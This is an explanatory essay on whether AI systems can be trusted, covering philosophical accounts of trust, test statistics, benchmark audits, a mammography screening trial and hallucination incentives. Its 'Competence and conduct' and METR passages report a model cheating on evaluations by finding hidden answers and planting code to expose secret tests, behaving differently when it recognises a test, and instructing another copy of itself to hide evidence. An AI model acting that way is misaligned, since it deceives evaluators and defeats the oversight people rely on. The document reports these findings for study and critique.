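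The committee decided not to publish the new draft until it had consulted technical experts. At a meeting in Boston on 15 October, those experts struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley reported on 3 November, in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026), that officials were "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules. For now, a lawyer who wants to keep out an unreliable AI system's conclusion has to rely on rules written for other kinds of evidence.

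## Can an AI system be trusted, or only relied on?

Some philosophers think people can't trust AI systems, because trust requires somebody who can answer for what they do. A lawyer can't cross-examine an AI system, for example, and a court can't jail one for perjury. Other philosophers see nothing wrong with the way people already talk about trusting a phone battery or a robot vacuum cleaner.

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to read chest scans. In tests, the system found 94% of lung tumours, while the hospital's radiologists found 90%. The hospital therefore has its radiologists read only the scans that the system flags. The system marks a woman's scan as clear, and her physician tells her so. Six months later, a second scan shows a tumour that was visible on the first, and the developers can't explain why their system missed it. The woman and her physician both relied on the system.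 Whether they also trusted it, and whether anyone betrayed her, depends on what trust is.

### The case against trusting machines

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, reports two versions of the argument that AI systems can't be trusted, both from 2020. Joshua Hatherley holds that trusting someone involves believing that they have your interests at heart and will act accordingly, and software has nobody's interests at heart. Mark Ryan holds that people can't trust an AI system because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. Buhr and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence in the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, make a similar argument about medicine, that trust requires attitudes people can't sensibly take towards AI.

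If the sceptics are right, the woman only relied on the system, and it can't have betrayed her because it never owed her anything. But she may well have trusted her physician, the hospital and the people who built the system, and any of them may have betrayed her. A chatbot can generate an apology for a mistake, but it can't compensate anyone or lose a licence.

Ryan warned that describing AI as trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. If the hospital tells the woman that "the AI made a mistake", she may not think to ask who decided that no radiologist would look at her scan. Hatherley worried that if AI became much better than physicians at diagnosis, patients would have to depend on it and would lose a relationship in which trust was possible.

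The sceptics still have to explain why so many people say they trust their devices. In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Viehoff (2023) writes that they can treat such talk either as a metaphor, as when a lecturer says her laptop loves to crash while she is teaching, or as a sign that the speaker wrongly imagines the device has something like a mind. This explanation fits the laptop but is less convincing for a radiologist who says she trusts the scan software, because she may mean it literally and know that the software has no feelings. If so, the sceptics may have defined trust too narrowly.

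### Trust without a responsible agent

C. Thi Nguyen defines trust as reliance with an "unquestioning attitude". As Viehoff explains it, a person with this attitude immediately accepts that the thing will do what they need, and tends to dismiss questions about whether to accept this. A climber can have this attitude toward a rope, and a walker toward the ground. A physician who sees "clear" on the screen and moves on to the next patient without a second thought trusts the scan system in Nguyen's sense.

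Nguyen describes well how people come to depend on their tools. But the physician could have the same attitude to a system that had never passed a test, so her trust may have no justification. When the tumour comes to light, she may feel betrayed by the system, as a climber might by a rope that snapped. She should ask whether she had good reason to stop questioning the system.

In 2020, Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò proposed a less demanding condition, which they call "simple" trust. A person has simple trust in a system when they are willing to rely on it for some goal and plan to do so without gathering more information about whether it can do the job. Suppose the physician compared the system's first 300 results with a radiologist's and then relied on the system without checking further. She has had simple trust in it ever since. If the hospital still audits a sample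 of scans every month, it relies on the same system without trusting it in this sense. After the missed tumour, the physician should probably start checking again, which means suspending her trust. Simple trust gives her no grounds for blaming the developers, though she might blame herself for stopping her checks too soon.

Philip Nickel's account does leave room for blaming the developers. He thinks a physician trusts a medical AI system when she lets it settle a question that matters because she predicts it will do this well and thinks it ought to, given what it is for. The hospital gave the system this kind of authority by letting it determine which scans no radiologist would see. If the system doesn't serve its purpose, Nickel directs the blame at its designers. One missed tumour needn't mean they did anything wrong, since the hospital knew the system would miss about 6% of tumours. It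 would be different if they had advertised a detection rate of 94% when the real rate was 70%.

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp start from trustworthiness, and argue that an AI system has it if the system meets the obligations that come from its function. A system for finding tumours ought to find tumours, much as a heart ought to pump blood, and neither needs intentions to have such an obligation. The system failed the woman this time, but it could still be trustworthy if it nearly always fulfils its function.

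The difficulty is that somebody has to decide what a system is for. An insurer might commission a system to reduce follow-up scans, and it could do this dependably while missing tumours that any patient would want found. A patient would be foolish to trust it, even if it fulfilled its function well. Simion and Kelp could answer that a system acquires the function of diagnosis once a hospital uses it to diagnose people. Its trustworthiness would then depend on the hospital's choices as well as its design.

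Ramón Alvarado accepts that AI systems can deserve epistemic trust, meaning trust as sources of knowledge, but no other kind, because they are tools for finding things out. This resembles the distinction Bennett drew for human experts between believing what they say and following their advice. The physician could believe the system's finding that the scan was clear and still decide for herself whether a heavy smoker who was losing weight needed another one. When she learns of the missed tumour, she should consider the system a less reliable source, but she has no reason to resent it.

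### Could both sides be right?

Viehoff doubts that distinguishing two kinds of trust, one for people and one for tools, settles the matter, because the two sides disagree about the same cases. Baier denied that Kant's neighbours trusted him, but Nguyen's account implies that they did if they had stopped wondering whether he would appear, even if they never thought about his goodwill or his commitments. Someone can also seem to trust another person while still checking on them, which is a problem for anyone who defines trust as relying without checking.

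Viehoff therefore treats the question as partly a choice about which concept would be most useful. He suggests that either would do if everyone knowingly used the same one. In practice people use the word differently, and he thinks opponents of the wider concept have overlooked a drawback of the narrower one: it limits people's ability to distrust machines. After what happened to her, the woman might reasonably say that she distrusts the scan system. If people can distrust only agents, she would have to say that she prefers not to rely on it, a weaker complaint that the hospital could more easily ignore.

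### Is an AI system like an instrument or an expert?

The physician can adopt any of these definitions and still not know whether to believe the system. Duede argues that neither the familiar reasons for believing instruments nor those for believing experts carry over to deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. In deep learning, a program adjusts a huge number of numerical weights until its outputs fit the examples in its training data.

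He doesn't think good test results are enough. Two systems that do equally well in testing can behave very differently in use, and unusual cases may be more common in the world than the test data suggest. With an ordinary instrument, people can also rely on the physical process that makes it work. In a Geiger counter, radiation passes through a gas with an electric field across it and knocks loose an electron, which knocks loose more electrons until there is enough charge to detect. Under the right conditions the charge has to form, whether or not the user understands why. Galileo kept improving his telescopes without an adequate theory of refraction, and the lenses bent light the same way regardless.

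Other instruments carry out a procedure that people worked out beforehand. A computer simulation of a double pendulum, for example, uses a known method to approximate the solution to known equations. Nobody checks every step, but a person with enough time could do the calculations by hand, and mathematicians can explain why the method works and when it doesn't.

A deep-learning system also carries out a calculation, and its developers can inspect every number in it. But they can't say what rule for recognising tumours those numbers amount to, so they can't say when the rule will fail. The system also differs from a Geiger counter, because no law of physics guarantees that it will flag a tumour. X-rays leave traces of the tumour in the image, but whether the calculation turns those traces into a warning depends on what the system learned from its examples.

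Experts also differ from AI systems in that other people can evaluate their reasons. A physicist can believe a theorem she can't prove because the mathematician who told her about it is well regarded and other mathematicians have reviewed the proof. These are reasons to think that good reasons exist, and they would be worthless if nobody had gone through the proof. As Hardwig wrote, a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. Even if a deep-learning system has reasons for its outputs, Duede argues, nobody can evaluate them. Some methods estimate which parts of an image affected a result, but researchers then have to infer the reasons from how the result would change if the image did, rather than read them as they would a mathematician's proof.

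Doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Duede could reply that aspirin is like Galileo's telescope, because the chemistry of pain doesn't change when a hospital buys a new scanner, whereas a rule that a system learned from the old scanner's images may stop working. This is a good reason to retest the system after such a change, but not to reject it. Duede also thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, and he expects part of the justification to come from new methods of observing and experimenting on the systems.

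Some philosophers think older kinds of evidence are enough. Baron claims that people can appropriately trust an AI system nobody can explain if they have a sound inductive basis for doing so. Fan replies that opacity rules this out. *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson, 2025) argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

A physician may be justified in believing a result and still not know that it is true. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten argue that doctors who form true beliefs from an opaque system's outputs are merely lucky, even when they have evidence that the system is reliable, because from their perspective the beliefs could easily have been false. Suppose the system clears two patients, one of whom has a tumour it missed. The healthy patient's physician is right to believe she has no tumour, but his screen would have looked the same if she had been the other patient. Even if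 this shows that he doesn't know she is healthy, it doesn't show that he should ignore the result, because acting on a source requires only that it be likely enough to be right.

### Does somebody have to understand the tool?

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, raises a problem that better test results wouldn't solve. Scientists have to trust colleagues whose work they can't check, and Koskinen thinks this trust also explains how they can depend on instruments they don't understand. People who cross a bridge trust the engineers and builders, not the bridge itself. Similarly, a biologist can use a microscope without knowing optics because somebody understands it and can take responsibility for it.

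For many AI systems there is no such person. Koskinen uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of "essential" opacity, under which a process is essentially opaque to someone if their nature prevents them from knowing everything about it that matters for judging its results. A trainee radiologist who doesn't understand a scanner can learn how it works, but no human could learn to follow the calculations of a large neural network, even one they helped build.

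Koskinen describes an experiment in which researchers designed a small, colourful patch that made image classifiers label a picture as a toaster, whatever else was in it. The researchers didn't fully understand why the patch worked so well. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but might not notice an equally bad mistake about a shadow on a lung.

Koskinen also considers whether a scientist and an AI system could together count as one agent, with the scientist taking responsibility for both. The philosopher Andy Clark points out that people rely on their memories without monitoring how memory works, so perhaps they could rely on software in the same way. Koskinen answers that this is fine in everyday life but not in research. Historians don't accept a recollection as evidence without question, because they know memory often fails. Scientists expect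 a claim to have a justification that others can examine, however someone first thought of it, and an opaque system may not provide one.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that people regularly take responsibility for things they don't fully understand. Parents, for example, have to answer for the damage their three-year-old does even when they don't know why he did it. Scientists don't fully understand their own thinking either, so by Koskinen's standard nobody, including the scientist, could take responsibility for a scientist's conclusions. Peters thinks developers can take responsibility for a system if they design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. He warns that demanding more would let developers excuse themselves by saying they didn't understand their own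 product.

Koskinen answered that developers can be morally and legally responsible for a system without being able to take informed responsibility for its conclusions. She wrote that scientists can trust one another's classifications only if someone can explain the basis for them on request. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) responded with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. She can point to the plaques, describe her training and cite her past accuracy. Her colleagues accept this explanation, although it may not fully describe what went on in her mind.

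Peters argues that software can offer something similar by highlighting the features of an image that most affected the system's result. Developers can check the explanation by covering those features and seeing whether the system does worse, or by comparing it with explanations from other methods. No single method is foolproof, but he thinks several together can justify trust in the developers. He also thinks this trust comes in degrees, and that research based on AI might deserve somewhat less of it than research by humans alone.

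The neuroradiologist's colleagues can check her conclusion by looking at the plaques, so they don't need to see inside her mind, which Peters is right to say nobody can do. Radiologists can also check an AI system's result when it circles a tumour that they can see once they know where to look. A warning based on a pattern that no radiologist recognises is harder to check. A report that a scan is clear is also hard to check, because there is nothing to circle. The woman's physician had only a clear result, and to check it a radiologist would have had to read the whole scan, which was the work the hospital wanted to save.

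Other philosophers doubt that science needs anyone who understands the system. *Of Opaque Oracles* offers AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample to Koskinen's view. Researchers can compare its predictions with shapes measured in the laboratory, even if nobody can follow how it made those predictions. Zakharova goes further, arguing that the implicit principles AlphaFold uses can themselves be scientific knowledge, despite their opacity, as long as they are properly integrated into the collective work of science.

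AlphaFold shows that researchers can have good grounds for relying on a system that no one fully understands. They still have to trust the people who did the experiments and reported how often the predictions were wrong. So Koskinen may be right that science needs responsible people, but those people could be the ones who test a system rather than ones who understand its calculations.

### Trusting the people behind the system

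If the woman's trust was really in people, she needs to know which of them, if any, failed her. The developers may have left small tumours out of their tests and kept quiet about it. The hospital may have used the system with an older type of scanner that nobody had tested it on. Her physician may have ignored a cough that had lasted for months because the screen showed "clear". In each case someone would have broken a commitment to her or to the people she depended on, and she could fairly feel betrayed. But if everyone did their job properly and her tumour was one of the 6% that the system misses, nobody betrayed her, just as a careful radiologist doesn't betray a patient by missing a tumour.

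She and the developers have probably never heard of each other, but she doesn't know who makes her pills either. Her confidence in both depends on a chain of vouching like the one Alfano and Huijts described for institutions. The developers publish their tests, a regulator or outside researcher examines them, and the hospital assures its physicians that the system is good enough to use.

An AI system needs testing even if the hospital trusts its developers, because honest and careful people can still build a bad system. But tests apply only to the version tested. When the developers release an update, the hospital depends on them to say what has changed and to report any new failures. Even if last year's version gave excellent results, the hospital would still have reason to worry if it learned that the developers had hidden a fault.

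Some people might prefer to say they trust the whole arrangement of software, staff and procedures. This makes sense, because the same software can be part of a good arrangement or a bad one. If radiologists had also read every scan without seeing the system's result, and their mistakes were unrelated to the system's, only 0.6% of tumours would have gone undetected. Under the hospital's rules, no radiologist read the scans with the 6% of tumours that the system missed. Since the software was the same in both cases, whoever wrote the rules is responsible for the difference.

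Because chatbots answer questions as a human adviser would, they make it easier to forget about these people. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, observes that people have to decide which AI "pseudoexperts" to rely on, just as they decide which human experts to trust. Bell treats AI systems as giving testimony, but only within a model. Similarly, a patient can ask about a chatbot's track record, as Goldman advised doing with experts, without imagining that the chatbot has given her its word.

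### What depends on the answer

The definition of trust does not affect how likely a result is to be right. Suppose that 2% of the hospital's patients have a lung tumour, and that the system and the radiologists each correctly clear 90% of patients without one. A patient cleared by the system then has about a 1 in 740 chance of having a tumour, compared with about 1 in 440 for a patient cleared by a radiologist. Ryan, Nguyen and a physician with no view on what trust is would all have to use these figures to decide whether another scan was worthwhile.

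The answer matters more when something has gone wrong. If people think the system betrayed them, they may overlook the manager who set the rules or the company that exaggerated its results. This is the best argument for speaking only of reliance, as the sceptics do. But people can avoid this mistake and still use the word "trust", as Nickel does by blaming the designers. A hospital can also make the mistake while speaking only of reliance, by saying that the software was unreliable and nothing more.

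It also matters to patients who need more than an accurate result, like the woman with breast cancer in Bennett's example. A system could ask about her work and her children and adjust its advice to her answers, which might make the advice better. But if the sceptics are right, it couldn't be committed to her as a physician can, and a hospital that replaced her doctor with the system would deprive her of that commitment, which accuracy doesn't make up for. Nguyen's wider definition of trust wouldn't solve this, because she could have an unquestioning attitude towards the system without it being committed to her.

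Whichever definition of trust is correct, the woman whose tumour the system missed can reasonably ask who decided that nobody would read her scan, and ask for a radiologist to read the next one.

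## What can test results and past performance show about an AI system?

The hospital in that example chose its scan system because, in tests, the system found 94% of lung tumours and the radiologists found 90%. If the tests included 100 tumours, the system's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 87% to 98% (a 95% confidence interval), so it might be no better than the radiologists. Tests with 1,000 tumours would narrow the range to between 92% and 95%. But only 2% of the hospital's patients have a lung tumour, so the developers would need about 50,000 scans to find 1,000 tumours.

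The system is also opaque, and philosophers disagree about what could justify relying on it. Some want transparency, meaning people can see how the system reaches its results. Others think a good record is enough if developers and users have tested the system properly, a view called computational reliabilism. Durán and Pozzi (2025) set out the arguments for and against each view in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*.

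### Looking inside the system

Kathleen Creel distinguishes three things a person might know about a program: how it works as a whole, how the code carries this out, and what happened in a particular run with particular data. Nobody could follow a whole run of a large neural network, as Koskinen also argues.

Researchers usually test a system by changing its inputs and watching what happens to the output. Datta, Sen and Zick published a method of this kind in 2016 and tried it on a system that classified people by income. The system classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam, who had never married and had left school after 11th grade, as low-income. He had $14,000 in capital gains, and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 are in that category. The analysis showed that his marital status, relationship and education had mattered most, though someone might have suspected his nationality.

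An analysis like this can expose discrimination, but it often comes from a second program, which may be wrong about the first. A bank could even choose a second program that makes its decisions look fair. If people check the second program with a third, the third needs checking too. Durán and Pozzi call this a transparency regress. They think it ends only when humans can inspect the last program themselves or when they take some program on faith.

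The regress may be less serious than they suggest. Peters proposes covering the features that an explanation highlights and seeing whether the system does worse, which checks the explanation against the system itself. But this is a test of the system's performance, so even a supporter of transparency relies on test results.

An accurate explanation can also leave people unable to tell whether the result is right. If a program classifies a mole as melanoma because it is asymmetrical and wider than 6 mm, a patient who learns this still doesn't know whether those are good reasons. The Cambridge dissertation *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust* points out that patients have the same difficulty when a physician explains how she chose a treatment.

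### Relying on the record

*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) proposed computational reliabilism for computer simulations, and philosophers have since applied it to medical AI. On this view, a belief is better justified if it comes from a reliable process, whether or not anyone understands the process. Durán and Pozzi call an algorithm reliable if it produces scientifically valuable results more often than not.

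They list three kinds of evidence, which they call reliability indicators. The first is technical performance, including how developers collected the data, wrote the code and measured the errors. A high score is weak evidence if the developers measured it badly. The second is how well the system fits established science. A drug-discovery program trained on reputable journals does better on this indicator than one trained on unvetted material. The third is what happens when other people scrutinise the results, for example in clinical trials, published criticism and reviews by regulators.

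Durán and Pozzi illustrate the third kind with BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that identified an existing drug, baricitinib, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team behind the system agreed to be cautious about recommending it for those patients. The researchers could have this debate without examining how the system worked internally, because the critics already knew something about the drug.

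"More often than not" is a low standard for medicine. A system that is right 51% of the time would meet it, but few patients should act on its diagnoses. How reliable a system has to be depends on what its users could gain or lose, so computational reliabilism needs something like the threshold rule, L/(L + G), which a physician could use to judge whether a record is good enough.

Durán and Pozzi raise a related objection. Suppose a system's diagnoses have always agreed with those of oncologists, and then it classifies one cancer patient as healthy. The system still counts as reliable, but they ask whether physicians are justified in continuing to use it. If everyone knew that it misses a few cancers, one more miss changes little. But if the miss reveals a pattern, such as a failure to detect tumours hidden behind the heart, physicians have reason to doubt every clear result for patients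 who might have tumours there, however accurate the system is on average.

Durán and Pozzi also worry about a "tyranny of the few". People rarely have all the relevant evidence about a system, so they may give too much weight to the few indicators they have. Durán and Pozzi mention a neural network that reportedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with 95% accuracy. A judge who knew only this figure might be impressed. The other two indicators would give him reason to doubt it. No established science connects the curve of a person's mouth with crime, and other researchers would want to know whether the photographs of criminals differed in some other way.

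### What 300 correct results prove

Suppose a hospital tries a system on 300 cases and finds no mistakes. If the system fails with probability p in each case, and the failures are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)^300.

If the true failure rate were 1%, the hospital would have had a 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials. With a higher failure rate, the chance would have been even smaller. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After n trials without a failure, this upper limit is roughly 3/n.

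A failure rate just below 1% still means almost 10,000 failures in a million uses. To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. Higher stakes therefore require more testing. The physician in an earlier example has to be right more than 99.5% of the time when she tells a patient that a lump is benign, and about 600 correct results in a row would be enough to show this. If the hospital had found one mistake in its 300 cases, the limit would be about 1.6% instead of 1%.

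A clean record is also weaker evidence if somebody selected it from several records. If a company builds 20 versions of a system that each fail 1% of the time, and tests each on its own 300 cases, there is about a 63% chance that at least one version makes no mistakes. If the company sells that version and advertises its perfect score, buyers will wrongly think it is better than the other 19. They can protect themselves by asking how many versions the company tested, or by testing the chosen version again on new cases.

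### New cases and new versions

The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble the cases the system will handle in use. Suppose a scan system fails in 0.1% of ordinary cases but in 20% of patients who have had part of a lung removed. If only one test patient in 1,000 has had this operation, the system has about a 70% chance of making no mistakes in 300 test cases. At a hospital that specialises in lung surgery, where one in ten patients has had the operation, the system's failure rate will be about 2.1%, more than twice the limit that the test seemed to establish.

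The second hospital could have found this out by testing the system on its own patients. Testing the unusual patients separately would also help, since an average over all 300 cases gives almost no information about a group of one or two.

The system itself can change too. A surgeon's skills also change, but usually less abruptly. Developers regularly retrain AI systems on new data, which changes the weights that produce the results. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) argues that a retrained system is still the same system only if it performs the same technical function, is judged by the same criteria of trustworthiness and meets them to a compatible degree. A system that reads scans could then remain the same system even if every weight had changed, while a small update could create a different one if it made the system much worse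 at finding tumours.

Ferrario's criteria for whether an updated system is still the same system give a sensible account of when its old record should carry over. But the hospital has to test the updated system to find out whether it meets them.

The new test can take less work than the first. Suppose the hospital runs both versions on 10,000 stored scans and their results differ on 40. The two versions' error rates on these scans can't differ by more than 0.4 percentage points, and radiologists only need to reread those 40 scans to find out which version did better. The hospital can't make this comparison if it has no access to the old version, or if the developers change the system without telling anyone.

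### When the test itself is faulty

AI companies often report how their models do on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with an agreed method of scoring. One benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 real programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model is given a description of a problem and the existing code, and writes a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes tests that the model isn't shown. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 after experienced engineers screened 1,699 problems, with three checking each one.

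The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 coding problems, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. The company took 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one case, the tests rejected any fix that didn't contain a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. If all 82 are faulty in ways like this, a programmer who solved every other problem in the benchmark but couldn't guess what the faulty tests required would score about 84%.

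The audit also found that models had been trained on some of the problems, which makes their scores too high. When OpenAI probed its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce the original programmer's fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning named the later version of the software that had introduced it.

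Some faults lower scores and others raise them, so nobody can correct a score by adding or subtracting a few points. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, also labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on the replacement benchmark's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. AI agents working with a human researcher judged 27.4% of the problems to be broken, and software engineers judged 34.1% to be. Some tests were too strict, while others were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.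 If 30% are broken, a model that solved every sound problem would score 70% on those alone, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must come from broken problems.

OpenAI has an interest in how people measure its products, but here it publicly admitted that its own advice had been wrong. Its audits are a good reason for buyers to keep some test cases private. For example, a hospital can test a system on scans from its own archive that the developers have never seen and whose diagnoses its physicians later confirmed.

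Even when the test problems are sound, evaluators may disagree about what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. But the model often cheated. In one task it found hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in others it hid code in its trial submissions that would reveal the contents of the secret tests.

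METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

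People could reach very different conclusions about what the model can do depending on which of the three numbers they saw. The 11.3-hour figure may be the most useful one for an employer who wants work done by the rules. A security team has more reason to worry about the other two, because a model that can get hold of hidden answers may be able to get other things too.

### A trial in a screening programme

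A test on stored cases also can't show what happens when people use a system at work. Radiologists, for example, may ignore its warnings, or stop looking carefully because they have the system. To find out whether patients do better, researchers can assign them at random to care with or without the system, as they would for a new drug.

The MASAI trial tested an AI system in breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard practice. In the other group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect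 cancers.

The main outcome was the rate of "interval" cancers, which screening missed and physicians diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. This measure is useful because it doesn't depend on the radiologists or the AI system being right at the time of screening. Follow-up reveals other missed diagnoses in the same way. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women (about 82 cases), and the control group had 1.76 (about 93 cases).

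The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to consider AI-supported screening no worse than the standard if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, and they did. But the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the true rate could be anywhere from 35% lower with AI to 18% higher. The range is wide even with more than 100,000 women in the trial because interval cancers are rare.

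Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.031). It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so the extra detections didn't bring more false alarms. The benefit appeared across ages and breast densities, but only for invasive cancers, which have spread into surrounding tissue. The AI group also had fewer large or aggressive interval cancers, though Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively. Radiologists had fewer readings to do in the AI group.

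This is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score, and it gives a health service good reason to consider the same arrangement, in which at least one radiologist reads every mammogram. The trial does not show what would happen if nobody read the scans that an AI system had cleared, as in the hospital that missed the woman's lung tumour. A health service with older equipment, or a newer version of the software, would also need to check that it got similar results.

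### Why chatbots give confident wrong answers

Users could cope better with a system's mistakes if it marked its doubtful answers, but chatbots often state false answers as confidently as true ones. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the AI model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

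The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. It can learn spelling from patterns that recur throughout the text, but no pattern would let it work out a stranger's birthday. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the share of such facts a model gets wrong will be at least about as large as the share that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but training it only to imitate text does little to encourage that answer.

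Later training should correct this, but developers want their models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks reward guessing. Of ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two models can each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70%. The second guesses and gets six of them right, so it scores 76% and ranks higher, despite giving 24 confident wrong answers.

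Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how sure it should be before it answers. For a confidence target t, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. This is the threshold rule for relying on a source, with a gain of 1 and a loss of t/(1 − t). With a target of 90%, each mistake costs nine points. The cautious model would still score 70, while the one that guessed would score 76 − 216, or −140.

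They want existing benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because developers could ignore a separate hallucination test if the well-known benchmarks still rewarded guesses. The change would help only if models can identify their doubtful answers, and there is some evidence that they can. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions in 2023, the probabilities it assigned to answers closely matched how often those answers were correct before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred outputs. The match was worse after that stage.

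GPT-4 is now several generations old, so users can't infer from this result how far to believe a 2026 model that claims to be 90% sure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in the peer-reviewed version of their work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that hallucinations persist even in state-of-the-art models. The GPT-4 test also used the model's internal probabilities, whereas most users see only words such as "probably" or "certainly".

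A user with enough questions can check calibration directly. A law firm could collect 200 answers that a chatbot gave with 90% confidence and have its lawyers check them. If about 180 are right, the firm can use the 90% figure for similar questions. If only 140 are right, it should treat "90%" as 70%. Results for contract questions might not apply to tax questions.

### Competence and conduct

A model that cheats on METR's tests by finding a hidden answer fails in conduct, meaning that it doesn't do what it was supposed to do. The cheating doesn't show a lack of competence, because finding the answer takes considerable skill. Human experts can fail in the same way. The physicians at Tuskegee had diagnosed their patients correctly, so a test of their diagnostic skill would have revealed nothing wrong.

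How an AI system behaves matters more as companies let these systems act as well as answer questions. According to METR, the incidents that OpenAI reported with GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to deceive people or get around restrictions. A better benchmark score would not solve this problem, because a more capable model can do more harm when it exceeds its authority.

A clean record is also weaker evidence of good conduct than of competence, because AI models can behave differently when they recognise a test. A tumour detector processes a scan the same way whether or not it is being tested. But if a model behaves well only when it detects a test, 300 successful trials don't show that it fails less than 1% of the time in ordinary use. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

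METR mainly tested what the model could do, because it thought limited capability was still the main thing preventing a catastrophic loss of control. It also noted some bad conduct, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour. In some of OpenAI's incidents, the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that people had caught this behaviour, because that meant they would probably catch something worse. It said it might worry more if future models seemed to behave much better, since they might only have learned to avoid detection.

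METR argues that good behaviour in a test is weak evidence unless people can also see what the model does elsewhere. It credits OpenAI with monitoring how its staff use the model inside the company, and with not training the model to change its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. If OpenAI penalised suspicious reasoning there, the model might learn to leave it out. A hospital can judge a tumour detector by its results, but some transparency seems necessary to judge the conduct of a model that may know when people are testing it.

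Outsiders rarely have deep access to a developer's internal systems. METR argues that nobody can confirm that a model isn't evading its monitors without such access, which a traditional evaluation before release doesn't provide. METR did its own evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR says their review didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR warns the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

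## Does agreement between AI systems count as independent confirmation?

People who doubt a chatbot's claim that two medicines are safe to take together can ask a different chatbot. Physicians give second opinions, scientists repeat each other's studies and appeal judges review trials for much the same reason, to catch mistakes. Such a check helps only to the extent that the checker doesn't repeat the first party's errors. A second laboratory that uses the same contaminated chemical will probably get the same wrong result, and two chatbots that learned from the same mistaken web pages may give the same wrong answer, even if competing companies made them.

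### Condorcet's jury theorem

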